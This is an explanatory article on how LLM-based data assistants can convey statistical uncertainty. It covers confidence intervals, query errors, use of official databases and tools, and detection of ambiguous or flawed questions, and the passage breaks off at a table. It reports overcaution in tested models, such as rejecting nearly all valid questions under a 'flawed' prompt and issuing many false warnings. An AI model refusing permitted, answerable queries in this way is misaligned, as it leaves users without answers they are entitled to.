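# Conveying statistical uncertainty honestly when language models answer questions from scientific data

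## How a question becomes a number, and what can be uncertain about it

A data assistant is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answers plain-language questions by querying or analysing a dataset. People use these systems to answer questions about climate, health or the economy that would otherwise need a programmer or a statistician. The answer is usually a sentence containing a number. That number is an estimate, and *What is uncertainty?*, a guide from Britain's Office for National Statistics, describes uncertainty as how an estimate might differ from the true value. Conveying this uncertainty honestly is harder in a data assistant's answer than in a printed statistical table, because the reader sees neither the data nor the steps that produced the answer.

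A question that sounds like a simple lookup can have an uncertain answer. *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026), the annual report of the UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO), ranks 2025 as the "second or third" warmest year on record. A data assistant asked for the year's rank will often give only one of the two.

### From the question to the sentence

*Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the language model in a system that answers questions from data as a "translator and summarizer". The model translates the question into code, a database or a computer runs the code, and the model puts the result into words. Errors can enter at every step, including before the model writes any code.

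The model first has to determine what the question means. "Warmest" could refer to the surface of the whole planet or to the sea alone, and "on record" depends on when the record ends. In early November 2026 Copernicus, the European Union's climate service, expected 2026 to finish as the second warmest year, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026). If it does, 2025 will drop one place in the ranking, and an answer that was right in January 2026 will be wrong a year later. Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) call this prompt ambiguity in *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses*. Their example is a car's fuel economy, which has no single value until someone specifies city or highway driving. More data will not resolve this ambiguity, so the model has to ask what the user means or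 set out the possible readings.

The next step is to choose a dataset, because no single dataset is the definitive record of global temperature. Six of the eight datasets that WMO combines are based on measurements from weather stations, ships and buoys, with statistical methods to fill the gaps (WMO, 2026). The other two are reanalyses, which combine past observations with a model to reconstruct temperatures everywhere. One of these, ERA5 from Copernicus, is a natural choice for an automated system. *CMIP-Forge* (2026) describes an assistant for climate scientists that downloads monthly ERA5 data and computes averages from them by itself. An assistant with access only to ERA5 returns ERA5's ranking, and its calculation would not show that another dataset gives a different one.

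Then the model writes code. For a database this is usually SQL, the standard query language, and researchers call the translation step text-to-SQL. For gridded climate data it is more often Python; *CLIMATEAGENT* (2025) describes a design in which some model-driven programs fetch the data and another writes the analysis scripts. A query for the 2025 question might look like this:

```
SELECT year, AVG(anomaly) AS mean_anomaly
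FROM monthly_temperature
WHERE region = 'global'
GROUP BY year
ORDER BY mean_anomaly DESC;
```

The query averages the monthly anomalies (differences from a fixed baseline period) for each year and lists the years from warmest to coolest. If someone asks in November 2026 and the table already holds January to October of that year, the query ranks ten months of 2026 against full years, and the place of 2025 in the list depends partly on which months of 2026 have come in. This is a silent error, a mistake that produces a plausible result and no error message. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes more generally that a valid, executable query can still select the wrong column, value or relationship.

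Finally, the model states the result in a sentence. A rank such as "third" gives the order of the years but not how far apart they are, so a near-tie and a clear gap read the same.

When the final sentence is wrong, the reader probably can't tell which step failed. Ahmed therefore recommends recording the decisions made along the way and scoring each step separately. He also compared an assistant that translates and executes directly with one that adds checks and may decline to answer. On 21 synthetic questions, the direct version gave eight confidently wrong answers and the checked version gave none. Both were 90% accurate on the questions they both chose to answer, so the gain came from refusing bad requests, not from better queries. The test was small, and it didn't cover the first step, interpreting the question, because both versions received questions that had already been interpreted.

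### Estimates, intervals and significance

Most of the vocabulary for uncertainty comes from statistics. Suppose, for example, that someone measures the surface temperature of a lake at 20 randomly chosen spots, and the readings average 15.2 °C. This average is the estimate of the lake's mean surface temperature. The readings have a standard deviation of 0.9 °C, which is roughly the typical distance of a reading from the average.

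A fresh set of 20 readings would give a slightly different average. The standard error measures how much the average would vary from one such set to the next. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of readings:

0.9 / √20 ≈ 0.20 °C

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. The multiplier is 1.96 for large samples and 2.09 for a sample of 20. With the 20 readings here, the interval is 15.2 ± 0.42 °C, or about 14.8 to 15.6 °C. An interval is hard to interpret without its confidence level, because a 99% interval from the same readings would be wider.

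According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016), the 95% describes how the method performs over many uses. If people compute 95% intervals repeatedly, and every assumption behind them holds, about 95% of the intervals will contain the true value. This does not imply that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the lake's true mean, though most people, including trained people, read it that way. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret these terms. In one of them, only about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers recognised all six false statements about an interval as false. Other researchers have criticised the design of that test, but the misreadings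 recur across countries and professions.

An effect size is how large a difference or relationship is, in stated units. If a second lake, measured the same way and with the same scatter, averages 14.9 °C, the effect size is 0.3 °C. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 0.9 °C. Because it includes zero, statisticians would call the difference "not statistically significant" at the usual 5% threshold. The P value is about 0.30, which means that if the lakes were equally warm and all the other assumptions held, a difference at least this large would turn up in about 30% of repetitions.

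Suppose there were 2,000 readings from each lake, with the same averages and the same scatter. The interval would narrow to 0.24 to 0.36 °C and the difference would become highly significant, but it would still be 0.3 °C, too small for a swimmer to notice. Statistical significance depends on both the amount of data and the size of the effect, so it can't be used as a measure of importance. In one study that Lytsy and colleagues reviewed, about a third of 707 pharmacists and pharmacy students thought that statistical significance could be used this way.

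Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. If an assistant says it is 90% sure of each of a hundred answers, about ninety should be correct. Likewise, about 95% of reported 95% intervals should contain the true value. Published science often falls well short of this. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and laboratory comparisons. If errors follow the usual bell curve, two measurements of the same quantity should differ by five times their stated uncertainty less than once in a million cases. Bailey found such disagreements up to 100,000 times more often.

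### Five sources of uncertainty

Those surplus disagreements have to come from somewhere other than the random scatter that the formulas describe. For an answer from a data assistant it helps to separate five sources, each with an example from the 2025 question:

1. Sampling and measurement error: stations, ships and buoys take readings at scattered points, and every instrument is a little off.
2. Gaps in data coverage, meaning the places, periods or groups for which usable observations are missing: the polar regions have few stations.
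3. Analytic choices, the defensible decisions that can change a result: one analyst averages all the datasets and then ranks the years, while another ranks the years in each dataset and takes the majority.
4. Disagreement between datasets: the eight that WMO combines do not all put 2025 in the same place.
5. A mistake by the system itself: the query counts an unfinished year as a full one.

The five categories overlap. Datasets disagree partly because their makers filled the same gaps in different ways, so adding up the categories as if they were independent counts some of the uncertainty twice. Keeping them separate is still useful because analysts assess them differently. An analyst can calculate sampling error from the readings themselves, but has to look at a map of the stations to find a gap in coverage, and has to rerun the analysis to learn whether a choice changed the result.

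Data and method can have a large effect on a forecast. Copernicus gave 2026 about a 20% chance of matching or passing 2024, the warmest year so far. Three days earlier, Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, had put the chance of passing it at 67%, based on an average of six datasets. The two forecasts differ in both data and method, so the gap cannot be attributed to either alone, and neither forecaster necessarily made a mistake.

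A 95% interval normally reflects only random sampling and measurement error. The lake interval, for example, was calculated only from the scatter and number of the readings. If the thermometer reads 0.5 °C too high, all 20 readings shift together and their scatter stays the same. The formula still gives 14.8 to 15.6 °C, although the corrected estimate, 14.7 °C, is outside that interval. If the boat never reached the deep end, or the code dropped half the readings at random, the formula would still give a plausible-looking interval. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, tells users of its survey estimates in *Sampling errors and confidence intervals* that the intervals reflect only sampling variability. Greenland and colleagues describe further conditions that must hold for the 95% to be accurate, including that any missing data are missing at random and that nobody chose the analysis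 because of its result.

Analysts can widen a margin of error to cover more sources of uncertainty. WMO's margin for a year's temperature combines the spread between datasets with the uncertainty of the pre-industrial baseline. In medicine, researchers have asked experts to estimate the likely biases of weaker studies and then widened the intervals to match, which works if one accepts the experts' judgement as data. But analysts have to make these adjustments deliberately, and an assistant that calls a standard statistics function will get the narrower margin.

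van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, offer a classification that helps with what the interval leaves out. They distinguish direct uncertainty, which concerns the fact or number itself and can take the form of a range or a probability, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence underneath and usually appears as caveats or a rating. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Approaches to presenting uncertainty in the statistical system* (2022) applies the distinction to an estimate of migration to and from the UK. A range of likely values, on the assumption of a representative sample, is the direct part. How officials collected the data, and which groups may be missing, is the indirect part.

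Van der Bles and colleagues also distinguish uncertain numbers from uncertain facts. The temperature of 2025 is a number, and its rank among other years is a fact in their sense, meaning one of a few possible categories. The rank is uncertain because the temperatures are, but how uncertain it is depends on the gaps between years. An error of a tenth of a degree in one year's figure won't change its order relative to the next year if they are half a degree apart, but can reverse it if they are a hundredth of a degree apart.

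Their review lists variability, inadequate measurement, limited knowledge and expert disagreement as sources of uncertainty. It doesn't list faulty queries, and in 2019 it hardly needed to, because they assumed that experts of some kind would assess the uncertainty. That assumption no longer holds when people use a data assistant. On the benchmark in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), the best agent, running on OpenAI's since-superseded GPT-5.5, got 57% of first attempts right. If the query is wrong, a 95% interval around its answer is useless even when it is computed perfectly.

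### What an honest answer contains

An honest answer has to include the estimate with its units, the margin of error with its confidence level, what the data cover, the assumptions behind the calculation, and how far the reader can trust the system's own work. For the 2025 question, the estimate is how far 2025 lay above or below its nearest rival, in degrees Celsius, and the margin of error applies to that difference. The answer should name the dataset, its version and the months included. It should also state the assumptions that "warmest" refers to the global surface average over a calendar year and that the record ends in December 2025. Finally, it should disclose that a model wrote the query, and whether anyone checked it or a second calculation agreed.

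Medical reports can fit much of this into one line. Van der Bles and colleagues quote an example from a review of trials of immunotherapy given after surgery or radiotherapy: a hazard ratio of 0.94, a 95% interval of 0.83 to 1.06, a P value of 0.35 and "high-quality evidence". The ratio corresponds to a 6% lower risk of dying over a fixed period. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and the rating covers the indirect uncertainty. The line includes no assurance that the arithmetic is correct, because readers can hold the named reviewers and the journal accountable for that. A data assistant has to provide that assurance itself.

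Shorter versions tend to lose information, and they can mislead even when every sentence in them is true. The International Agency for Research on Cancer correctly puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", which reflects how strong the evidence is that each causes cancer. Many readers have taken this to mean that the two are equally dangerous, which the agency never claimed. Summaries can also mislead without anyone intending it. Van der Bles and colleagues recount how the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons left out most of the intelligence services' warnings about thin evidence. The official inquiry found no deliberate distortion.

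A data assistant could mislead a reader even if everything it says is true. Suppose it reports that 2025 was cooler than 2023 in the ERA5 dataset, that the calculation used all twelve months of both years, and that the query ran without errors. If it doesn't mention that other datasets show 2025 as warmer, the reader would take the ranking as settled.

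## Taking figures from the source instead of the model's memory

Anyone who builds a data assistant first has to decide where its numbers will come from. The model can recall a figure from its training, read one in a document or on a web page, or query an official database. A query has the advantage that someone else can rerun it to check the number.

### Recalled figures

A language model produces figures by predicting text, not by looking them up. It tends to get a figure right if the figure appeared often in its training data, and otherwise to produce one of a believable size. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, found that models reproduce some recent economic statistics precisely but are less accurate for older ones.

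Revisions to published data can lead a model to recall the wrong figure. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of economic growth within weeks and revise it as more data arrive. If an agency first published 2.0% and later revised it to 2.6%, a model might recall 2.3%, which the agency never published. Models also blend figures from neighbouring periods.

The figures a model recalls for older data can be close to random. The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes a test in which two British data scientists asked chatbots for the UK's quarterly economic growth in 1973. The official figure for the first quarter is 4.9%. A version of Meta's Llama model without web access gave 0.5%, −1.5%, −0.8% and −0.7% in four successive runs.

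### Documents and web search

The obvious remedy is to tell the model which source to use. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), tested this with a simple request. They asked ChatGPT for a table of economic growth rates in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. The blog Conversable Economist quotes the prompt and the results:

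| Condition | Prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 10 | 34% |
| A new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
| Same conversation, with the report loaded | 5 | 14% |

The results appear there under the product name ChatGPT, with no model version, so they are hard to compare with other tests. The percentages also can't be shares of fully correct tables, because five tables can only give multiples of 20%. They are probably shares of individual figures. Each table should have 56 (seven countries and eight years), or 1,400 in all. These aren't independent tests, because a model that uses an old edition of the report, for example, will get many figures wrong at once. The test shows that ChatGPT was unreliable on this request, but five prompts in the last condition are too few to show that loading the report made things worse.

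It is still surprising that loading the report didn't help. A later and harder test, *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), suggests that finding the right page and reading it correctly are separate problems. Its questions concern US Treasury Bulletins, and answers had to match exactly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got less than 1% right from memory and 11.3% with web search. Given the right pages as PDF files, it got 57.1% right, and this rose to 65.4% when the testers first converted the pages into cleaner text. OpenAI has released better models since, so today's scores are probably higher. On one question about federal debt, models took figures from a different government office and used the wrong definition of debt, but the answer was off by only about 0.5%, so a reader would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

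Web search works much better for news. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial chatbots questions about same-day BBC reports in February 2026, and the best systems scored above 90%. But the questions were multiple-choice, so the right answer was always among the options. Several outlets also often report the same event, whereas a statistic may appear in only one cell of one table, surrounded by similar numbers. Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez, at the Urban Institute, a US think tank, found that models explained concepts in education and workforce data well, but the quality of their answers fell sharply when a question required a specific figure.

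Search results also vary from run to run. In the 1973 test, Microsoft's Copilot got all four quarters wrong on the first attempt and all four right on the second, with the same prompt. Google's Gemini was right, but the summary at the top of Google's search page gave 9.6% for the first quarter, even though the correct official page was the first result below it.

### Letting the database answer

The IMF's alternative, also called StatGPT, uses the language model only to write the request. Official databases already accept requests in a standard format called SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange), which statistical agencies have used since the early 2000s. The system works roughly as follows:

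1. The user asks a question in ordinary language.
2. The model identifies the dataset, the countries, the indicator and the period.
3. It writes these into a structured query.
4. The user can check the query before relying on the result.
5. The agency's database runs the query and returns the published figures.

For the G7 table, the query would have to contain something like this:

```
dataset:    World Economic Outlook, October 2025 edition
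countries:  CAN, FRA, DEU, ITA, JPN, GBR, USA
indicator:  NGDP_RPCH  (real GDP, annual % change)
period:     2018 to 2025
```

The second step is the difficult one. A slide in *StatGPT*, an earlier IMF presentation (Hurree Gobin, 2024), lists 15 places someone might look for US growth and inflation figures. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) lists 11 indicators that the same kind of request could mean, including two versions of the consumer price index.

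According to Tebrake and colleagues, this design returns the exact published figure "every time". That holds if the database works and nothing alters the number on its way to the user, but the query could still request the wrong series. In an example from Tebrake's slides, a general chatbot gave a debt figure of 117.1, when the IMF's October 2024 report had 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. A query system would never return 117.1, because that number isn't in the database. But it could return 97.594 to someone who wanted gross debt. The IMF's codes for the two series, GGXWDG_NGDP and GGXWDN_NGDP, differ by one letter.

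This is why the user's check matters, and why the system should show the query in words as well as codes. Few people would notice the wrong letter in a code, but many would notice "net debt". The check does little for someone who doesn't know that there are two kinds of debt. A later section covers questions that have more than one reading.

In the Market Research Society's description of StatGPT, a language model writes the answer from the returned data. A model can still swap two columns or attach the wrong year at this stage, so it is safer for the program to insert the figures directly or print the returned table below the answer. The two data scientists thought the approach sound in principle, though in mid-2025 they had seen only demonstrations of it.

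### What gets lost on the way

A language model can give an exact figure but leave out the information needed to interpret it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that produces much of the world's comparative economic data, described this problem in July 2026. An answer can omit the figure's reference period, the footnote about a revision, the notes on method, and sometimes the name of the institution that produced it. The OECD concludes that quality now depends on every step between producer and reader, and wants statistical offices to monitor how AI systems reword their figures.

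The OECD's evidence on revisions is indirect. It cites a study in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research articles 30 times each and never mentioned a retraction. The OECD suggests that systems may overlook withdrawn statistics as often, but this is an open question. A live query avoids part of the problem because it reads the current database, but it doesn't show the reader that the number has changed.

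Even very old figures can change. In the 1973 test, two pages on the website of the Office for National Statistics (ONS) gave different growth rates for that year, apparently because the office had revised the first two quarters between 2018 and 2025. Someone who quotes the older page is giving a real figure, but it no longer matches the current series. An honest answer would read: "4.9% in the first quarter of 1973, from ONS series IHYQ as of 5 June 2025. An earlier version of this series gave a different figure."

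A data assistant can only say which edition a figure comes from if it keeps track of versions. *imf-mcp-server*, a third-party program that connects language models to IMF data, treats each past edition of the *World Economic Outlook* as a separate dataset and hides these editions unless the model requests them. This default is sensible for someone who wants the latest number, but wrong for someone checking what a finance minister could have known in October 2025. If the answer omits the edition, neither reader can tell whether the figure is the one they need.

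The G7 table has a similar problem. In any edition published before the end of 2025, the 2025 column contains forecasts, printed to the same number of decimals as the results for 2018. SDMX has a field for the status of each observation, with codes for estimates, forecasts and provisional values, but the assistant has to request this field and show it. Margins of error are harder to provide because many official series don't include them. Agencies rarely publish a 95% interval for economic growth, and the size of past revisions is often the best available guide to the uncertainty.

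With each figure, the assistant should at least store the source institution, dataset, edition, series code, reference period, status and time of retrieval, together with the query itself. The answer to the question about 2025 could depend on the edition, because climate centres update their temperature records as late reports come in and methods improve.

### When someone has to calculate the answer

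A database can only return figures it already contains, and many scientific questions also need a calculation. Dotter and Shao (2026), in *Trusting your LLM*, found that models were much more accurate on complex statistical data when they ran code than when they tried to reason their way to the result. The builder again has to choose whether the model writes that code itself or selects from code that experts have already tested.

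*Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou, Qian and Leung, 2026) compared the two options on seven hydrology tasks using five years of climate model output. The tasks ranged from summarising river flow at six gauges to a 23-step comparison of rainfall, evaporation and runoff with observations. In one condition, the language model wrote a Python program from scratch. In the other, it could only select tools from a catalogue of 24, set their options and connect them into a plan, which a separate program then checked and ran. The model received the same information about the data in both conditions.

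Six language models tried each task four times, for a total of 168 runs per condition. Zhou and colleagues counted a run as a success only if its numbers matched those of a reference analysis bit for bit. If a run crashed, they sent it back to the model with the error message, up to three times.

| Outcome | Tools, first attempt | Tools, after repair | Own code, first attempt | Own code, after repair |
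|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 137 | 143 | 9 | 15 |
| Silent error | 8 | 8 | 27 | 66 |
| Obvious error | 0 | 3 | 21 | 37 |
| Crash | 23 | 14 | 111 | 50 |

On the first attempt, the models succeeded 82% of the time with tools and 5% without. Crashes and absurd results matter less to a reader who sees only the finished answer, because nobody would believe them. Among the runs that produced a believable answer, 75% were wrong when the models wrote their own code, and about 6% were wrong when they used the tools. Letting the models repair their code raised the 75% to 81%. Models can use an error message to fix whatever stopped the program, but they get no message when the method is wrong.

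One of these silent errors came from GPT-5, which treated coastal grid cells as all land, though they are partly ocean, when calculating the water balance of large river basins. The chart looked right, and the basin averages were within 1–2% of the reference. Asking a second model wouldn't necessarily have helped with errors of this kind. On another task, five of the six models made the same mistake of averaging daily river flow by month before looking for extremes, which removes most of them.

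Even with the tools, eight silent errors remained, all from one small model, o4-mini. They included all four of its attempts at the water-balance task, where it treated "1985–1989" as two years instead of five. The tools then did the calculation correctly, but for the wrong period, which is the same weakness as a perfectly executed query for net debt.

The grading probably exaggerates the difference. A referee who commented on *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* in September 2026 asked whether some "silent errors" came only from rounding or from equally valid methods, and pointed out that if the reference analysis used the same tools, any mistake in the tools would go undetected. But strict grading can't explain most of the gap. Even if all 27 first-attempt silent errors were correct, the models' own code would have succeeded in 21% of runs, against 82% with tools.

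The cause of the improvement is less clear. The referee asked whether the models that wrote their own code could also call the tested tools. If they couldn't, the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of having good tools from the benefit of being restricted to them. *HydroMind* (2026) separates the possible causes better by comparing the same coding agent alone, with hydrology tools, and with both the tools and a set research procedure.

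The result also rests on only seven tasks, all from one field and one climate simulation, each attempted 24 times per condition (168 runs). The runs are good evidence that tested tools can prevent errors in units and averaging, since those steps no longer depend on the model, but they can't provide an error rate for health surveys, economic data, or even global temperature. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) use the result in *From FAIR to AWARE* to argue that datasets should carry their own handling instructions, but they also note that the size of the effect comes from a single study.

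Tools also need upkeep, because if a new version of the climate model renames a variable or changes its output format, an old tool may keep running and return wrong numbers. The catalogue covers only the analyses its makers expected. Zhou and colleagues warn that when a request falls outside it, some models will still assemble an answer from whatever tools are available.

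## Deciding whether the data can answer the question

An official database or a tested tool will run any request it can parse, so the assistant has to decide beforehand whether the data can answer the question. A question can fail in three ways:

- It has several valid readings. "What is the score for EGFR in lung cancer?" asks about a gene, and a cancer database may have several columns that someone could call a score.
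- It has a false premise. "How much warmer was 2025 than 2024?" assumes that 2025 was the warmer year, but 2024 is the warmest so far.
- The database doesn't hold the answer. "What is the 3D protein structure of the EGFR gene product?" has no answer in tables of gene expression and mutations.

In *Query Carefully*, Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025) used the two EGFR questions to test an assistant for OncoMX, a database of cancer biomarkers. They cite a study of a commercial text-to-SQL product in which 20% of users' questions were problematic, for example because they were ambiguous or didn't match the database.

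### A definition of ambiguity

Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *ABISS*, define these terms formally. Let q be the question, D the database, and K any background knowledge the system has, such as a note that "on record" means since 1850. The function f(q, D, K) gives the set of SQL queries that correctly answer the question. Then:

- q is ambiguous if |f(q, D, K)| ≥ 2, meaning that it maps to two or more non-equivalent queries.
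- q is unanswerable if f(q, D, K) = ∅, meaning that no query answers it.

Two queries are non-equivalent if they would return different results for at least one possible state of the database. Background knowledge can create an ambiguity as well as remove one. For example, if the system's notes contain two definitions of "heatwave", a question about heatwaves is ambiguous even if the user words it carefully.

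Under this definition, a question can be ambiguous even if every reading gives the same answer on today's data. "Was 2025 among the ten warmest years?" might refer to the Earth's whole surface or only the sea, but if the answer is yes either way, the model doesn't need to ask which is meant. A prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) applies the same idea by instructing the model to base its decision on the different answers it can reliably give, not only on ambiguity in the wording.

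The definition works less well for questions with false premises. "How much warmer was 2025 than 2024?" maps to a single query, which subtracts one year's temperature from the other's, so the definition counts it as a valid question. The false premise shows up only in the result, as a minus sign that the model could drop when writing the answer. An assistant therefore has to check premises after running the query as well as before.

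### How often models notice a flaw

In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice flawed questions. They took 1,800 questions from two standard text-to-SQL benchmarks and made a flawed version of each. For most of the nine types of flaw, a language model rewrote the question to introduce exactly one flaw, and a second model and human reviewers checked the result. For the remaining type, they kept the question the same but removed part of the database description. They then gave all 3,600 original and flawed versions to sixteen models under three prompts.

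| What the prompt said about the question | Flaws detected | Valid questions that got a query | Valid questions judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 99% | not measured |
| It may contain errors | 67% | 90% | 83% |
| It is flawed | 93% | 52% | 32% |

Under the ordinary prompt, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected only 49% of the flaws. Newer models tended to do better than older ones from the same company. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 detected 26%, and its later GPT-6.1 Sol detected 42%.

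The last row of the table shows why the paired design matters. The 93% score on flawed questions is misleading on its own, because the prompt described every question as flawed, including the valid ones, and the models mostly accepted this. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, detected 97% of the flaws but wrote a query for only 0.4% of the valid questions. A program that rejected every question without reading it would score about the same. *AgentAbstain* (2026) also pairs its tasks, so that a model gets credit for holding back only if it also acts when it should.

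Half of the questions in PremiseSQL are flawed, which makes warnings look more reliable than they would be in practice. When told that the question might contain errors, the models classified as invalid about 70% of the flawed questions and 17% of the valid ones. If 200 of every 1,000 real questions are flawed, in line with the 20% above, the models would give about 140 justified warnings and 140 false ones. When told that the question is flawed, they would give roughly 190 justified warnings and 540 false ones. The number of false warnings also depends heavily on the model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also detected about 70% of the flaws under the milder prompt, but it misjudged only 1% of the valid questions, which would mean about eight false warnings. These estimates hold only if real users' flawed questions resemble the constructed ones, and they may not.

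Ambiguity was among the hardest flaws for the models to detect. Under the milder prompt, they detected only 24% of ambiguous questions, but more than 90% of contradictions, such as a request for an episode that both won and lost the same award. To detect an ambiguity, a model has to find a second reading of the question, whereas a contradiction is visible in the question itself.

In one example, the question is how many serious allergies a patient has, but the database records descriptions of allergies and not their severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the descriptions for "serious" and "severe", which could return zero for someone with a life-threatening peanut allergy. GPT-5.4 noted that there was no severity field and counted all the allergies. Zhipu's ChatGLM-5.1 declined to write a query. Under the benchmark's rules, any complete query is a failure to abstain, so only ChatGLM-5.1 behaved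 correctly. That standard is too strict for a data assistant. A count of all recorded allergies, or an answer that shows two readings of the question side by side, is useful if it is clearly labeled as such.

### Asking the user

If a model may have misread the question, the natural remedy is to let it ask. Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Asking but Missing*, tested how far this helps. Their example is "Which districts had the most withdrawals?", which could refer to the number of withdrawals or the amount withdrawn. Suppose that the data look like this:

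| District | Number of withdrawals | Total amount |
|---|---|---|
| North | 900 | 1.8 million |
| South | 600 | 2.4 million |

In SQL, the two readings differ by a single expression:

```
ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC       -- North comes first
ORDER BY SUM(amount) DESC    -- South comes first
```

A model might get correct answers to its questions about how to handle ties and missing values, follow them exactly, and still rank by number when the user meant amount. Hu and colleagues repeatedly found this pattern, in which the model's questions were relevant but didn't address the decision that determined the result.

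In their experiment, twelve models answered 1,534 questions by writing Python programs. Each model first listed the decisions that seemed still open and asked about them. A second language model was given the benchmark's reference program so that its answers would match the user's intention as the benchmark defined it. The original model then wrote its program. Execution accuracy, the share of programs that returned the same result as the reference, rose for all twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 72% to 82%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 38% to 66%.

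Hu and colleagues then traced the remaining errors of four models. For each model, the largest category was errors from decisions it had never asked about, ranging from 39% of errors for Qwen3-Max to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These shares are approximate because a language model labeled the errors, and human annotators agreed with its labels on 84% of a sample of 120.

A user couldn't have settled some of these decisions either. One question asked which school in Contra Costa County, California, had the most test takers. The model asked which county column to use, how to resolve ties, which name to display and what to do about missing counts, but not whether to leave out rows without a school name, which in this table are summary rows. Its program returned a blank instead of Dougherty Valley High. Few users would know about the summary rows, so the assistant has to find them by looking at the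 data.

The reference program's output also doesn't always match what the person asking wants. When several users tied for the fewest views, the reference program returned all of them and the model returned one. The model's answer counts as an error even if the person only needed an example.

A checklist helps models find more of the open decisions. A free-form request to list them raised three models' accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points over direct answering. A prompt that named five areas to inspect (the data, the rules for inclusion, the method, the form of the result and the boundary cases) added another 10 to 18 points. But Hu and colleagues derived the five areas from models' errors on the same benchmark, so the gain on other data may be smaller.

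Simply asking more questions also helps, but some of them are wasted. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.8 to ask a simulated user a set number of questions before writing its query. Accuracy rose from 65% with two questions to 89% with ten. With ten, an average conversation included about three questions on matters that weren't critical and nearly two that the user couldn't answer. When the model planned its questions in advance, it planned 4.1 on average but asked only 3.3, because a few answers were enough to make it confident. Li and colleagues then put the plan in a list outside the conversation and blocked the final query until the model had asked or deliberately dropped every question. The share of cases with a wrong answer and at least one unaddressed ambiguity fell from 10.5% to 8.2%.

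They also count a correct answer as a separate outcome when it rests on an unchecked guess. Ordinary accuracy scores treat such answers as successes, but the same guess would fail for a user who meant something else.

Even a well-chosen clarifying question doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Sullutrone and colleagues tested eight open models in conversations with simulated users. When the models relied on their own diagnosis of the problem, they asked a clarifying question in only 41% of the conversations about ambiguous requests. When the test supplied the correct diagnosis, they nearly always asked, yet they still produced the right result for only 32% of ambiguous requests on one set of databases and 40% on the other. This suggests that models also have trouble using the answers they get, whereas Hu and colleagues found that the main problem came earlier. Errors in the benchmark may explain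 part of the shortfall, because two experts judged only 75% of a sample of its reference queries correct.

### Declining before writing a query

Saxer and colleagues tried prompting a model to decline questions it couldn't answer from the data. They gave Llama 3.3, an older open model, 80 questions that OncoMX can't answer as worded, ten in each of eight categories. Given only rules about when to decline, the model recognised 37% of them as unanswerable. With five worked examples each of answerable and unanswerable questions, it recognised almost 80%. The program chose the examples most similar to the question being tested from the other questions in the set, so a user's question that is less like the examples might be harder to catch.

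The model almost always recognised that a question was unanswerable when the database had no suitable column, as with the protein structure. It recognised at most half of the questions that depended on missing values, such as a request for genes overexpressed in "Martian cancer tissues". The database description listed a tissue column but not the tissues in it. A query for a value that isn't there usually runs without an error and returns an empty table or a count of zero, which a reader could mistake for a finding. The builder can prevent this by having the program look up the column's values first. The model recognised at most three in ten of the questions that could refer to more than one column, usually finding one that fitted and not checking for others.

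Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRefusal*, avoid relying on what the model writes. While a language model reads a question, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, in each of its layers. These may show a mismatch between the question and the database even when the model would go on to write a confident query. The method has four steps:

1. The language model reads the database description and the question.
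2. The program copies the hidden states from a layer near the middle of the model.
3. A small separate network, trained on labelled examples, converts them into a probability p that the question is answerable.
4. If p is below a threshold τ, the system declines. Otherwise the model writes the query.

The builder chooses τ. A higher value blocks more bad questions but also more good ones. The method reached an average F1 score of about 88% with each of two small open models on four sets of questions, one of which was about reading comprehension rather than databases. F1 combines the share of bad questions caught with the share of refusals that were justified. The check adds about two milliseconds, whereas methods that generate ten answers and compare them take at least half a second.

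Ren and colleagues suggest that the signal is strongest in the middle layers and fades before the model writes, but their evidence is thin. Accuracy was 85.0% with the middle layer and 84.4% with the last one, a difference of about two questions in a test of 300. It is still plausible that models detect more than they act on. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise many ambiguous questions when asked to, but that even the models that sought clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

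LatentRefusal needs about 300 labelled examples for each new field and access to the model's hidden states, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer to outside builders. It also puts ambiguous and unanswerable questions in a single category, so it can block a query but can't tell the user what is wrong or what to ask instead.

### Choosing between the options

An assistant that has noticed a problem can respond in four ways.

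| Response | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
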